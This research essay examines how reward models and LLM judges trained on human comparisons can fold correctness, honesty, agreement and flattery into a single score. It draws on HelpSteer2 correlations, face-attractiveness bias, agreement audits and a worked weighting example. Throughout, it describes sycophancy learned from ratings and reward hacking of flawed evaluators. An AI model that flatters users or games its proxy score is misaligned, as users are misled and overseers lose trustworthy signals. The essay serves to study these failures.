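# Do learned objectives merge distinct human values into one proxy?

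## Reward models, proxies and three ways values can merge

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number rating how good the reply is. Developers of AI assistants use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People or other language models compare replies, and the reward model learns to predict which reply will win. Developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. A training target learned from data in this way is called a learned objective. People want several things from an assistant, including useful help, honest answers and no flattery, and one learned number may not keep these separate.

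A user plans to sell bread by subscription, charging $10 for a box that costs $7 to make, and assumes that a third of the town will sign up within a year. The user asks an assistant for an opinion, and it generates two replies. In one, it calls the plan inspired and wishes the user luck. In the other, it points out that nothing supports the sign-up figure and suggests a trial with fifty households. A rater must then choose the more helpful reply.

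A rater who picks the second reply may have found the advice useful, or may have looked at the forecast and rewarded accuracy. A rater who picks the first may have enjoyed reading it, or may believe that a nervous founder needs encouragement. The training data will include the rater's choice but not the reason for it.

Real rating tasks look like this. One in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reads "Determine which response is more helpful." In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues told crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest (i.e. better)" response and mostly let them decide what counted as helpful. That instruction combines helpfulness and honesty in a single choice before any model learns from the ratings.

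Later guidelines are more careful. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present a public set of some 40,000 comparisons. Raters graded each reply for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and helpfulness before ranking the pair. Helpfulness was an overall grade that took in the other four, and there was no separate grade for honesty or flattery. Raters also wrote a sentence or two to justify each ranking. Of these justifications, 49.4% used words related to correctness, 49.5% used words related to coherence, 31.2% used words about length or detail, and only 16.5% used words such as "helpful" or "useful". A keyword count misses a good deal, so the true shares are probably higher. Still, raters plainly gave different reasons for the same kind of choice.

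Instructions can narrow the reasons raters have for preferring a reply. Raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had a reference answer and put correctness first, using fluency and politeness only to break ties. But a business plan has no reference answer, and even a clear criterion does not guarantee a label that reflects it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the evaluation a person would reach after considering everything relevant from the label they give with limited attention. In the bread case, the warm tone is visible in the first line, while the flaw in the forecast takes some thought to notice.

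### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on example replies written by people. They then collect pairs of model-written replies to the same prompt and ask raters to mark the better one. Each resulting record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one.

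The reward model learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two replies to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives them, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. It rises to about 0.73 if A leads by 1 point and about 0.88 if A leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives the raters' choices as high a probability as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 4.2 means little on its own.

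*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a convenient way to fit comparisons, not as a theory that human values lie along a single scale. According to the paper, the score represents whatever aspects of a reply the raters were going by on the examples they saw. If raters of bread plans went by tone, the score measures tone, even if the developers call it something else.

The last step is optimisation. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, which is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. The algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Developers can instead leave the policy unchanged, sample N replies to each prompt and return the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-N. Both methods move the assistant's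 behaviour towards whatever scores highly, and training can amplify a mistake in the score.

A language model, called an LLM judge, can also take the rater's place. It may label the pairs a reward model learns from or supply the score directly. The simplest prompt in *AIR* (2025) has the judge rate overall quality from 0 to 9. Wang and colleagues used a longer prompt, telling the judge to consider correctness, clarity, relevance, instruction following and level of detail, then give one helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Outsiders can read the criteria in a written rubric, but they can't tell from it how much each one counted in a particular score.

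All these scores are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that developers optimise in place of what people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that any proxy compresses a rich set of human concerns into something much smaller, so that different behaviours receive the same score. Their example is a flawed evaluator that cannot tell a valid proof from a fabricated argument. They add that with an LLM judge, the target is a compression of another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. They offer this as a hypothesis. Shared scores are often harmless, since two equally good replies should score the same. The problem arises when a bad reply scores as high as a good one, or higher.

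### Helpfulness, honesty, correctness, agreement and flattery

A reply is correct if its claims are true and it covers what the user asked for. It is honest if it reflects the information the model has, meaning that it matches the answer the model gives when nobody has hinted at a preferred one and leaves no false impression by omission. By this definition, a model that gives every user the same wrong figure is incorrect but not dishonest. A reply is helpful to the degree that it advances what the user is trying to do.

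Agreement means that the reply takes the user's stated or implied position. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measure it with a number between 0 and 1 that, by design, does not depend on whether the position is true. Flattery is more praise than the user or the user's work merits. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting a position, which is agreement, from praise, which concerns how favourably the reply evaluates the position or the person. For example, "Brilliant question, though your figure is wrong" praises the question without agreeing with the user.

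Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that the facts or the situation do not warrant. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also mention insincerity and self-seeking. It is hard to know what either would mean in a language model, so there is good reason to define sycophancy by behaviour. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. Under their rule, a reply is sycophantic if it moves towards a cue from the user, such as "I think this can't fail", and loses accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction by doing so. Warmth, empathy and genuine agreement do not count by themselves. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is unclear how consistently people would apply it at scale.

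Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition, agreement with a false position. This definition is easier to measure, but it is less suited to the reply that calls the bread plan inspired, because "inspired" is not false in the way a wrong sum is.

In ordinary cases most of these qualities travel together. Suppose the bread seller says that the margin on each box is 30%. That is right, since $3 of every $10 is left after costs, and the reply "Yes, 30%" is correct, honest, helpful and agreeing all at once. Now suppose that the user has divided by the cost instead of the price and says 43%. The qualities come apart. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort replies to simple sums and factual claims into a grid of this kind:

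| | The user says 30% (right) | The user says 43% (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| The reply agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| The reply says otherwise | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement, if the reply gives 30% |

They include a case only if the model gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question. Without that check, the model might say a wrong "yes" because it doesn't know the answer. Praise can be added to a reply in any of the four cells, so they vary it separately.

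The grid also shows a problem for training. If the data came only from users who were right, every acceptable reply would both agree with the user and be correct, so a score based on either agreement or correctness would fit the ratings equally well.

### Aggregation, substitution and entanglement

People who say that a score "merges" values may mean any of three things, and these call for different evidence and different repairs.

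Aggregation combines separate assessments into one number. Suppose a judge gives the candid reply about the bread plan 9 for correctness and 3 for warmth, and gives the flattering reply 3 and 9. With equal weights, both average 6. With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for warmth, the candid reply wins by 7.2 to 4.8. The judge has graded correctness and warmth separately and soundly, so any dispute is about the weights. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) models a preference in roughly this way, as a list of weighted quality dimensions, and lets both the dimensions and the weights change from one comparison to the next. That seems right, because warmth should count for more in a condolence letter than in a margin calculation.

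With substitution, the score rewards a different quality from the one the developers intended. Suppose the reply "The margin is 43%" scores higher because the user has already said 43%. The user's statement does not affect whether the figure is correct, so it should not change a measure of correctness. Shapira and colleagues describe the general case as an "agreement is good" heuristic, which a reward model can learn if raters favour replies that match the user's premise. This heuristic can go unnoticed for a long time, because if users are right in nine cases out of ten, a score that rewards only agreement will favour the correct answer in those nine. Adjusting the weight on "correctness" will not help, because the score with that label measures agreement.

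In entanglement, a subtler kind of merging, a model's judgement of one value shifts with another value, even though the test items vary the two independently. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked language models to rate sentences for grammar alone, on a scale from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model with publicly available weights, gave −3.77 to a sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages, though both are fully grammatical. Human ratings of grammar and morality were nearly uncorrelated across the test sentences, at 0.05. The model's grammar ratings responded to grammar as well as morality, so this is not wholesale substitution. The effect was far from universal, and for grammar it appeared largely in models with publicly available weights.

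These faults can occur together. If a judge tends to give warmer replies higher correctness grades, and a developer then averages the correctness grade with a warmth grade, warmth counts twice in the final score.

The fact that a score is one number doesn't show whether values have merged in any of these ways. A university that ranks students by their average mark still has their separate marks for chemistry and French. Similarly, a single number can rank replies whether the assessments behind it are distinct or confused. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to vary one quality while holding the other fixed and see what changes. The qualities are also correlated in human ratings, so a model that reproduces this correlation has not necessarily introduced a confusion of its own.

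### Activations and directions

The score is also a poor guide to what a model represents internally. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). According to Liu and colleagues, this list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 in GPT-3. A reward model commonly computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in one such list.

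A simple reward model might have a final list of only two activations, c for correctness and a for agreement with the user, each either 0 or 1, and score replies as c + a. A correct reply that contradicts the user (c = 1, a = 0) and a wrong reply that agrees (c = 0, a = 1) both score 1, so the score doesn't distinguish them even though the activations do. If the weights change so that the score is a alone, the wrong reply scores 1 and the correct reply scores 0. This is substitution, and it occurs even though c is still in the list and still accurate, because the score no longer uses it.

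Real models seldom devote a single entry to a recognisable property, so researchers look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations along which a property varies. A simple way to find a direction for agreement is to average the activations over many replies that agree and subtract the average over many that do not. To measure how far a new reply lies along that direction, researchers multiply its activations by the vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. They compare two directions using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

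If a direction sorts examples well, the information is present in the activations, but the model's output may not depend on it, as with the unused c. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Ablation removes a direction, and steering adds some multiple of it. If adding the agreement direction makes the model endorse more false claims but leaves its praise unchanged, that is evidence that agreement and praise have separate effects on what the model writes.

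## How separate qualities run together in human ratings

People who grade something on several qualities tend to let their overall impression influence every grade. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after studying the grades that army officers gave their men. The officers graded physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but the grades were more closely correlated than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could be.

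A rater who reads the two replies about the bread plan can make the same error. Suppose she enjoys the flattering reply and gives it the top grade for helpfulness. To grade its correctness, she has to work out whether a third of a town would really subscribe to a bread box. It is easier to give the reply another high grade because it seemed good. If she does, her grade for correctness partly measures how much she enjoyed the reply.

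Grades can also be correlated because the qualities themselves are. A wrong answer to a tax question rarely helps anyone, so even a rater unaffected by the halo effect would give most wrong answers low grades for both correctness and helpfulness. A high correlation between two grades therefore doesn't establish a halo effect. Better evidence would be a grade that changes with something irrelevant to it, such as a correctness grade that goes up when the reply opens with a compliment.

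### Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which about 1,000 annotators in the United States graded 21,362 replies, two for each of 10,681 prompts. Each annotator graded a reply from 0 to 4 on the same five qualities as in HelpSteer3-Preference. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer, used the same five scales but had only one annotator for each reply. In both datasets, the same person gave all five grades, so a halo could easily have formed.

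The table gives the correlation of each grade with helpfulness, where 1 means the two rise together in a straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. The last column shows how well HelpSteer2 annotators agreed on each grade after filtering. The measure is a version of Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Grade | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
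|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

The correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness is so high that the two grades are interchangeable for most purposes. Correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness (0.943 squared), up from about 73% in the first HelpSteer. Anyone who knows a reply's correctness grade can predict its helpfulness grade with a typical error of about 0.4 points on the five-step scale.

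Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to better language models. Almost every reply in HelpSteer2 is coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. A quality that barely varies can't explain much of the difference between helpful and unhelpful replies, so that difference depends mainly on correctness. This explanation is sensible and also fits the fall in the figure for coherence. The figure for verbosity suggests that annotators did not simply reward length, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage for training. However, it is weak evidence about halo, because "verbose" is closer to a description than to praise, and a rater who likes a reply has no particular reason to call it verbose.

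NVIDIA also changed how it collected the grades. At least three annotators graded each reply, and two more were added if the helpfulness grades differed by more than 2 points. The published grade is the average from the three annotators who agreed most closely. The vendor also removed annotators who regularly disagreed with the others, and filtering at various stages discarded about half of all annotations.

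Removing annotators who disagree could change what "helpful" means in the ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect genuine preferences, that one annotator may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Someone who always reads it as "informative" will answer consistently, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal that others read it differently. If most annotators put accuracy first and a few put support first, a vendor who removes people for disagreeing will tend to remove the few. Agreement will then rise, and the remaining helpfulness grades will look more like correctness grades.

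It is unclear whether this happened in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can disagree because of individual preference as well as misunderstanding, and they kept disagreements of up to 2 points partly for that reason. Filtering can change labels substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from other preference data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

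*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward models select training data, compared one HelpSteer2 annotator's helpfulness grades with the others' and put a single annotator's reliability at 0.62. Taken at face value, this figure and the 0.943 suggest that a reply's correctness grade matches its helpfulness grade far better than one person's helpfulness grade matches another's.

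But the two figures are not like for like. The 0.62 describes one person, whereas the 0.943 relates averages over three people, and averaging cancels some individual error. A standard formula, known as Spearman-Brown, converts the reliability R of one rater into the reliability of a three-rater average:

three-rater reliability = 3R / (1 + 2R)

With R = 0.62, the result is 0.83. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give two other estimates for a single rater, 0.48 from all the annotators and 0.78 from only the three kept for each reply. These convert to about 0.73 and 0.91.

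If an annotator's errors about correctness were unrelated to the same annotator's errors about helpfulness, the correlation between the two averages could not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Annotators agreed about equally well on correctness (0.793) and helpfulness (0.791), so that ceiling would lie somewhere between 0.73 and 0.91. The observed correlation of 0.943 is higher, which suggests that errors in one grade carry over into the other.

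A halo would produce this pattern, but so would an honest mistake, because a rater who wrongly believes that a claim is false will mark the reply down for correctness and then, reasonably, for helpfulness. The argument also relies on rough numbers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn that their estimates describe the annotators and not exactly the published grades, and the excess is only about 0.03 with the highest estimate. This excess is modest evidence of shared error, but it does not measure a halo.

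A better design would have one group of people grade correctness and another grade helpfulness, so that one person's impression could not affect both grades. A warm first line that appealed to everyone would still raise both. To detect this halo effect, researchers need examples in which the quality people are supposed to judge stays the same while the distracting quality, such as warmth, varies.

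### Attractive faces and image quality

Researchers have come closer to testing this with images than with text. Developers of image generators also train on human comparisons, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested whether an attractive face is mistaken for image quality. Psychologists have long known of an attractiveness halo effect, in which people credit attractive individuals with unrelated merits such as happiness and success.

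In the study, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces. They believed a computer had generated every face, but half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The participants then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar they found each face, from 0 to 100.

The main test used only the two real photographs in each set. A camera took both, so Mannering and colleagues assume that they are about equally faithful. A participant who judged only fidelity should have had no reason to favour the more attractive face. Yet participants tended to rank it higher, and chance alone would rarely produce so clear a tendency (p = 0.0018 with the fidelity wording and p = 0.0006 with the aesthetic wording). This is a halo effect when the question is about fidelity, but it is hardly an error when the question is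 about aesthetics, since people may reasonably find an attractive face more pleasing to look at.

The link with attractiveness persisted but was weaker when people ranked by fidelity than when they ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Mannering and colleagues also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard with chess-style Elo ratings, matching attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones. The generated faces led by about 131 points with the aesthetic wording and 117 with the fidelity wording. By the usual Elo formula, those leads correspond to winning about 68% and 66% of contests, so asking about fidelity reduced the generated faces' advantage only slightly in this comparison.

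The study has some weaknesses. The sample is small. Participants rated attractiveness after they had ranked the faces, so a high rank may have encouraged a high rating. Good lighting can also improve both a photograph and the look of the person in it.

A second experiment avoids the first two problems. Mannering and colleagues took 100 images of faces and used software to change 40 facial attributes, one at a time and by varying amounts. They then scored the resulting 16,000 images with five reward models trained on human preferences. In four of the five, the score correlated most strongly with the edit for attractiveness, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. Two scoring models that weren't trained on human preferences showed no comparable pattern. Edits can damage an image, so the researchers also scored unedited photographs with the one reward model that had real images in its training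 data. Its scores still correlated with attractiveness, at 0.35.

ImageReward was the exception among the five, with a correlation of 0.30. Its raters were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and whether the image matched the text. PickScore's raters just clicked on the image they preferred, and its correlation was 0.64. This fits the experiment on wording, although ImageReward's raters also wrote descriptions and gave numerical grades before ranking the images, which may have slowed them down.

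A fidelity score that rises with a face's attractiveness is an example of substitution, in the sense used earlier. The corresponding worry for assistants is that raters mistake agreement with the user for quality.

### Whether raters reward agreement

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave an explanation that became common for why assistants flatter people. They labelled the features of replies in a public set of human comparisons and used a Bayesian regression to estimate which features predicted the reply people preferred. People tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, according to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). If raters reward agreement, a reward model trained on their choices will probably reward it too.

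This explanation leaves out that a reply can match the user's beliefs because the user is right, in which case a rater should prefer it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore audited three sets of human comparisons with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid.

The grader is a language model that works in two steps. It first finds the claims in the user's message and labels each one. For example, "The Earth orbits the Sun" is valid, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported by evidence, and "Remote work is more productive" is contested because there is evidence on both sides. Other labels cover partially valid claims, claims based on religion or values, and personal experiences that nobody else can check, such as "My boss yelled at me today." The grader also records how open the user seems to criticism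 and how much harm could result from wrongly agreeing with the user or wrongly correcting them.

In the second step, it rates the reply's agreeability from 0, a strong challenge, to 6, explicit validation. The levels in between are soft challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, omissions and implicit validation. For example, if a user asks how vaccines cause autism, a reply that mentions "various theories" and calls the science "still debated" counts as implicit validation because it treats a settled question as open. Fixed rules then combine the claim's label with the reply type to determine whether the reply agreed inappropriately.

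To check the grader, three members of the team labelled 299 replies and discussed the cases on which they differed. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275. It marked the other 24 as inappropriate agreement where the majority saw none, so it somewhat overcounts such agreement. On 99 further examples, it matched the labels agreed by experts on 92.

The audit covers HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF comparisons from crowdworkers. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two replies, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues split each choice into pairs. They kept only conversations in which the user made at least one claim. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable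 minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Gap (points) | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Tie | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The gaps are positive but small, and in every dataset the commonest result is a tie. If people simply liked flattery, one would expect more than this. One would also expect the preference to survive when the user is wrong, and here the datasets disagree:

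| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This is true of HH-RLHF, where the preference shrinks to 3.4 points for invalid moral claims, but not of moral claims in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, a wider gap than for valid factual claims. This result gives some support to the view that raters like flattery.

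Still, this preference is not general. When Chatbot Arena users were wrong but seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 points, so voters slightly favoured the reply that challenged them more. Only about 18% of the Chatbot Arena conversations had moral or interpersonal content. The audit reported any category with more than 100 pairs, so the figure for a single category can be much less precise than the totals.

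The yes-or-no verdict on inappropriate agreement shows the same pattern. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred reply agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 8.8%. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, is 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The grader also checked for the opposite fault, challenging a user who was right. Preferred replies did this less often than rejected ones in all three datasets, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a dislike of mistaken correction, which is not sycophantic.

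Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ because people take on different roles in each. A Chatbot Arena voter picks a favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator takes part in a project about diverse values and may judge more deliberately. Language doesn't explain the difference, because the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points. Nationality alone doesn't explain it either, because annotators in the United States favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points but favoured challenge by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves. The topics and the models behind the replies also differ, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the instructions as the experiment with faces did.

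I would not put much weight on small differences in these tables, and neither should anyone who plans to build on them.

 

The gap was also positive in every dataset when two other language models graded the same comparisons, at 7.1 to 10.2 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 for Community Alignment. But any two graders gave the same verdict (first reply more agreeable, second reply more agreeable, or tied) only 54% to 61% of the time. The overall direction seems reliable, but a figure such as −2.3 could easily change sign with a different grader.

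The audit also has the same problem as HelpSteer2. It records which reply people chose and how agreeable that reply was, but does not hold the replies' other qualities constant. If one of the two models in a Chatbot Arena vote writes better and also agrees more, its wins count towards the gap even if voters cared only about the writing.

All of this is consistent with the finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs. But it weakens the inference that raters simply like flattery, because much of the preference appears when the user's view has some merit.

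A reward model could still learn to favour flattery even if its raters do not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may favour agreement because it is correct, but a model may learn to associate agreement with reward in general. The model learns only from the raters' choices, which barely distinguish agreement from correctness if most users are right. The audit did not test this directly, since the researchers trained no model on the human choices and instead used rubrics for an LLM judge in their training experiment.

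## How training on comparisons produces a single score

An example with just two qualities shows how a reward model can come to reward flattery that its raters never wanted. Suppose that every reply has some amount of helpfulness, h, and some amount of flattery, f, and that the reward model's score is a weighted sum:

r = w_h × h + w_f × f

Training has to find the weights w_h and w_f. The loss for each preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the rater's choice. Let Δh be the preferred reply's lead in helpfulness and Δf its lead in flattery, either of which can be negative.

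loss = −log sigmoid(w_h × Δh + w_f × Δf)

Now suppose that the two leads are equal in every training pair, so that a reply that is two units more helpful is also two units more flattering. If d is the shared lead, the loss becomes

loss = −log sigmoid((w_h + w_f) × d)

The weights now appear only as a sum. Weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (2, −1) all add up to 1, so they have the same loss on every training pair, even though the last set penalises flattery. Testing on fresh pairs from the same source won't distinguish them, because all four will get the same accuracy. They give different score gaps when one reply is a unit more helpful and a unit less flattering than the other, as the candid reply about the bread plan might be.

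| Weights (helpfulness, flattery) | Chance that a reply one unit ahead on both qualities wins | Chance that a reply one unit more helpful but one unit less flattering wins |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (2, −1) | 0.73 | 0.95 |

In statistical terms, these weights are not identifiable. A survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), calls a model identifiable if no two sets of scores predict the same probabilities. Whether a model meets this condition depends on which comparisons the data contain. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimising the loss recovers the true choice probabilities whenever some score could have produced them, but only for the kinds of pairs that occur in the data. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same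 point about reward models for language, where a score difference is meaningful only if similar training comparisons connect the features involved.

### Qualities that nearly always move together

Real qualities are never perfectly correlated, and every pair in which they diverge helps to separate the weights. Linear regression gives a rough idea of how much the correlation costs. With two predictors whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated weight grows by the variance inflation factor:

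1 / (1 − r²)

The correctness and helpfulness grades in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of r = 0.943, which makes the factor about 9. Standard errors are therefore about three times as large as they would be with uncorrelated qualities, and offsetting this would take about nine times as many examples. This is only an illustration, because a reward model is not a linear regression, the 0.943 relates grades of single replies rather than differences within pairs, and HelpSteer2 has no grade for flattery.

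Suppose that the two replies in each pair always differ by one unit in helpfulness and one unit in flattery. A correlation of 0.943 then means that the same reply is both more helpful and more flattering in about 97% of pairs. In the other 3%, or about 285 out of 10,000 pairs, one reply is more helpful and the other is more flattering. Only these pairs carry any information about how the two weights differ.

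Those 285 pairs would be enough to recover the raters' weights if the raters judged them well. Raters who cared only about helpfulness, with weights of (1, 0), would choose the more helpful reply in about 208 of them, while raters who weighed both qualities equally would choose it in about 143. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large. But the result depends on about 65 choices out of 10,000, all from pairs in which tone and substance compete. If raters decide just under a third of these pairs on tone alone, the fit gives equal weights even though the raters, on reflection, care only about helpfulness. A real reward model also weighs thousands of activations instead of two, so it has many more combinations to separate.

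Pukdee and colleagues treat the general case with a quantity they call connectivity. It is low when two candidate scores differ on replies that matter but hardly differ on the training pairs, and their upper bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/connectivity. For a score that is a weighted sum, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary least. If two qualities each have variance 1 and their correlation is r, this eigenvalue is 1 − r, in the direction "more helpful but less flattering". At r = 0.943, it is 0.057, compared with 1.943 in the direction "more of both".

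### What decides between equally good fits

When the comparisons fit several sets of weights equally well, training still returns only one. Regularisation, a penalty that developers add to keep weights small, can determine which. A common version penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so a slight penalty selects the even split. The resulting score puts half its weight on flattery, although no rater asked for that. Penalising the sum of absolute values would not favour any of the three, because that sum is 1 for each.

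The even split also depends on the two qualities being equally prominent in the network's activations. Suppose instead that flattery varies twice as strongly, so that the final layer contains h and 2f. The weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares are then 0.2 on h and 0.4 on 2f, giving a score of 0.2h + 0.8f. On the conflicting pair, the more helpful reply's chance of winning falls to 0.35. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the same ratio even without a penalty, because each step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature.

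It is harder to say which features a deep network will learn easily. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) discusses earlier studies which found that networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. A compliment takes a few words and looks much the same under any prompt, whereas checking a sales forecast requires some arithmetic and knowledge of towns. Flattery is therefore plausibly easier to learn than correctness, though this is an argument by analogy, not a measurement.

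A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it starts from. Christian and colleagues trained two reward models with identical settings on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons, one starting from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Google's Gemma 2 2B. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma-based model favored words about relationships. The gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. The pretrained models already differed in the same way before preference training.

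With another dataset, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons rose from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it. A reward model based on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000. A plausible explanation is that ordinary preference data contain little about whether love is greater than freedom, so the reward model keeps the starting model's leanings on that question. The experiment shows that identical comparisons can produce reward models with different values. It doesn't show that helpfulness and flattery behave this way, and the one-word answers it tested are very different from business advice.

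### When raters apply different criteria

The explanation so far assumes that every rater weighs the qualities in the same way, but real raters weigh them differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion they applied.

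They prove that a Bradley-Terry score fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating an option picked at random from the whole set, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. Their proof of a related result uses an example with three options and three groups of raters. The same numbers can be applied to three replies to the bread seller. The entries show how much each group values each reply.

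| Reply | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid check of the forecast | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Friendly reply with one mild tip | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Polite filler | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The candid reply has by far the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% to 40% in a head-to-head vote. But the mild reply beats the filler 90% of the time, which gives it the highest Borda count and therefore the highest fitted score. The best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for the mild reply, 1.03 for the candid one and 0 for the filler. These scores predict that the mild reply will beat the candid one 54% of the time, but it wins only 40%. Without the filler, which only 10% rank first, the candid reply would have the highest score.

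The Borda count doesn't reflect how strongly raters prefer one reply to another. The 60% value the candid reply 7 units more than the mild one, but their votes would count the same if the gap were 0.01 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but for a minority, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Training on everyone's choices teaches the assistant to leave it out.

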